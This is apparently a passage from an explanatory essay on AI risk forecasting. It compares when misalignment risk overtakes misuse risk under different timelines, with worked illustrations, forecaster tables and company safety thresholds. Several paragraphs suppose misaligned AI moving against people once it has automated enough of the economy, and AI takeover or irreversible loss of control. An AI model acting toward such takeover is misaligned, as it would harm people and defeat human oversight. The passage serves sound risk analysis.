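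Misaligned systems may also face delays that faster AI progress doesn't shorten. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander puts the earliest date for AI to move against people at about 2030, after it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Factories and robots take time to build even when a superintelligence designs them. Adding a two-year delay for misalignment to the formula gives misuse a lead of 3 ÷ speed + 1 years, which never falls below one year however fast AI improves. The delay is much shorter or absent if misalignment is dated to when people irreversibly lose control rather than to when AI kills them.

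### Defences and open models

Defences also need calendar time. DNA screening requires companies and perhaps legislatures to agree on rules, and vaccine factories take years to build. Fast AI progress leaves less time for this, so it can make misuse more dangerous even as it shortens the period when misuse is the larger risk. Both optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave this as a reason to expect more risk when progress is rapid. They disagreed about how well the world would respond. Some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

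If timelines are slow, misalignment may overtake misuse because new defences have reduced misuse risk. Suppose that misuse risk in the first illustration is 2%, and that new defences cut it to 0.5% eighteen months after the multiplier passes 3. If the multiplier doubles every 6 months, misalignment overtakes misuse in month 7, long before the defences are ready, so they don't affect the crossing. If it doubles every 24 months, the multiplier is about 5 when the defences start working, and misalignment risk is about 0.9%. Misalignment then becomes the larger risk at once, 11 months earlier than it would have without the defences.

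Defenders have the least time to spare in cybersecurity. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares public discoveries before and after January 2026 and finds a sharp acceleration for software vulnerabilities, a modest one for mathematics and no dramatic one for optimisations (ways to make programs run better). The comparison leaves out discoveries that AI companies have kept private. More discoveries help whoever uses them first, and a company that takes three months to install an update gains little if AI finds the flaws in its software three months sooner.

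Where companies' safeguards hold, attackers have to wait until a model with downloadable weights catches up. In the second illustration, a lag of nine months would raise the attackers' delay from 12 months to 21. Misuse would then lead by 15 months at today's pace, and the lead would disappear at about 1.7 times that pace. If the makers of open models also use AI to speed up their research, the lag would shrink as progress accelerates, and misuse would keep a lead until progress reached 2.25 times today's pace.

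Misuse risk from open models starts later but continues after the leading companies have fixed their own systems, because nobody can recall the weights or add a classifier to every copy. A state that can steal a model avoids the lag altogether. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe for training it and perhaps the weights. Misuse risk would then jump at the same stage when *AI 2027* has misalignment risk overtaking it.

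### Safeguards on one side, and power grabs

Safeguards that reduce only one risk can move the crossing further than most disagreements about misuse do. In the first illustration, with misuse risk at 1%, the curves cross at a multiplier of 5.2. If safeguards prevent 80% of misuse but no misalignment, misuse risk falls to 0.2% and misalignment is already ahead at a multiplier of 3. If they prevent 80% of misalignment but no misuse, the crossing moves up to a multiplier of 10, however fast capabilities grow. That delays it by about 6 months if the multiplier doubles every 6 months, and by almost two years if it doubles every 24 months.

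Counting human power grabs as misuse also delays the crossing. Suppose that at every level the risk from power grabs is half the misalignment risk, and the risk from other misuse stays at 1%. Misalignment risk then overtakes misuse risk at 2%, which it reaches at a multiplier of 6.9. If power grabs are as dangerous as misalignment, misalignment risk never overtakes misuse risk, however fast progress is.

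### Risk by the date AGI arrives

Some forecasters have asked directly how AI risk depends on timelines. In a thread on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, one forecaster estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe for each period in which AGI might arrive.

| AGI arrives | Chance of arriving then | Chance of existential catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
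| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

Weighting each risk by the chance of arrival gives an overall risk of about 50%. The forecaster divided the half of futures that go well into three groups. In a tenth of all futures, alignment turns out not to be very hard. In a fifth, researchers solve it mostly through difficult technical work, and in another fifth they also get a lot of help from governments and from agreements to slow down. More time would help most with the technical work, because the field could train more people. The effect on agreements is less clear, because a delay would probably bring more warning signs but might also let less careful developers take the lead.

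The risk falls by less than a third between the first row and the last, even though the AGI arrival dates are decades apart. The forecaster's reasoning is almost entirely about alignment, so the figures are probably mostly misalignment risk. If they are, the date of AGI could determine which risk is larger only if misuse risk were between 45% and 65%, far above any published estimate of it. Shorter timelines also make little difference. The forecaster gave only an 8% chance to the five years that Lifland and colleagues now consider the most likely, but moving all the probability to those years would raise the total risk only from 50% to 60%.

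Timelines change when the risk comes much more than they change its size. The thread's forecast of how dangerous AGI would be assumes that AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the chance of a catastrophe by 2050, which its median expert thought rapid progress makes five times as likely. The two forecasts seem to disagree sharply, but they cover different questions, since with slow progress AGI may not have arrived by 2050.

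Takeoff speed may matter more than the arrival date. A reader commenting on *The Problem*, an essay about the dangers of superintelligence, thought AI takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work with nearly human-level AI before it became obviously superintelligent. The EA Forum forecaster expected a much smaller reduction from waiting until after 2060.

Greenblatt's risk figures can't be wholly independent of how quickly AI reaches each capability level, because part of the risk depends on what people do in the meantime. This undermines the result that the capability level of the crossing hardly moves. In the first illustration, a doubling time of 24 months means about three and a half years between multipliers of 3 and 10, which is roughly the window the reader had in mind. If people used that time to cut misalignment risk to a third, the crossing at 1% misuse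 risk would rise from a multiplier of 5.2 to 8.1 and come after 35 months instead of 19. In the fast case, it would still come after 5 months.

### Which orders survive a change of timelines

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* explains that a superhuman coder can't arrive later than a superhuman AI researcher, since coding is part of AI research. Faster or slower AI progress could make the two milestones coincide, but it couldn't reverse their order. Misuse risk isn't guaranteed to come before misalignment risk in the same way, as the example of the attackers' delay shows.

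Estimates tied to capability depend least on timelines. Greenblatt's three levels and Bowman's three chapters keep their order on any timeline, because each requires more capable AI than the last. But harm from misuse may not come before harm from misalignment. If attackers are slow to exploit new models and progress is fast, a model could become capable enough for misalignment to be dangerous before anybody has used its predecessor to build a weapon.

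The order in which the companies reach their thresholds is already partly settled, and new forecasts can't change that part. Anthropic turned on its safeguards for weapons in May 2025. According to Cotra, the company recently told investors that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, and she thinks it already has. That puts about 18 months between Anthropic's misuse threshold and when AI began to transform its research, or 14 months if the early warning in July counts. By OpenAI's declarations, the gap was 7 to 16 months. For both companies, a threshold for AI research is only a rough marker for misalignment.

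In *AI 2027*, the weapons threat comes a little under two years before the superhuman researcher. The order stays the same on other timelines, but the gap can change. It is about 15 months if the researcher arrives in February 2027, the earliest of the November forecasts, and about two and a half years if it arrives in mid-2028.

Amodei's dates are less robust. In a 2024 interview quoted in *The Problem*, he expected models to reach Anthropic's safety level 3 that year or the next, and level 4 at any time from 2025 to 2028, so the gap between the levels could have been anywhere from zero to about four years. His warning of September 2026 includes a deadline for misalignment but no date for biological misuse. If AI accelerates and a bioweapon still takes months to make, the swarm could come first.

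Estimates of cumulative risk by a fixed date are the most sensitive to timelines. Saeri and colleagues' five-year figures, in which misuse is the larger risk, are consistent with a steady misuse hazard and a misalignment hazard that doubles every year. Under those assumptions, cumulative misalignment risk overtakes cumulative misuse risk in the sixth year, after the forecast period ends. If faster progress made the misalignment hazard double every six months, the crossing would come in the fourth year, and answers to the same survey question would rank misalignment higher.

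Karnofsky's nearcast has a crossing point only if alignment and containment succeed. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on Cold Takes, he describes scenarios in which transformative AI arrives fairly soon and the world has prepared very little. In such a world, people might never reach the crossing point, after which misuse is the main remaining worry.

Forecasters have good reason to want an order that doesn't depend on dates. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how many experts' timelines lengthened during 2025 before the mood reversed within months. Programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. The same programme lists four reasons why AGI could still be a long way off. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where experts, including Greenblatt,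 disagreed about how much automating AI research would speed up progress. In the first illustration, that disagreement is about the doubling time, which changes the date of the crossing by years but barely changes the capability level at which it happens.
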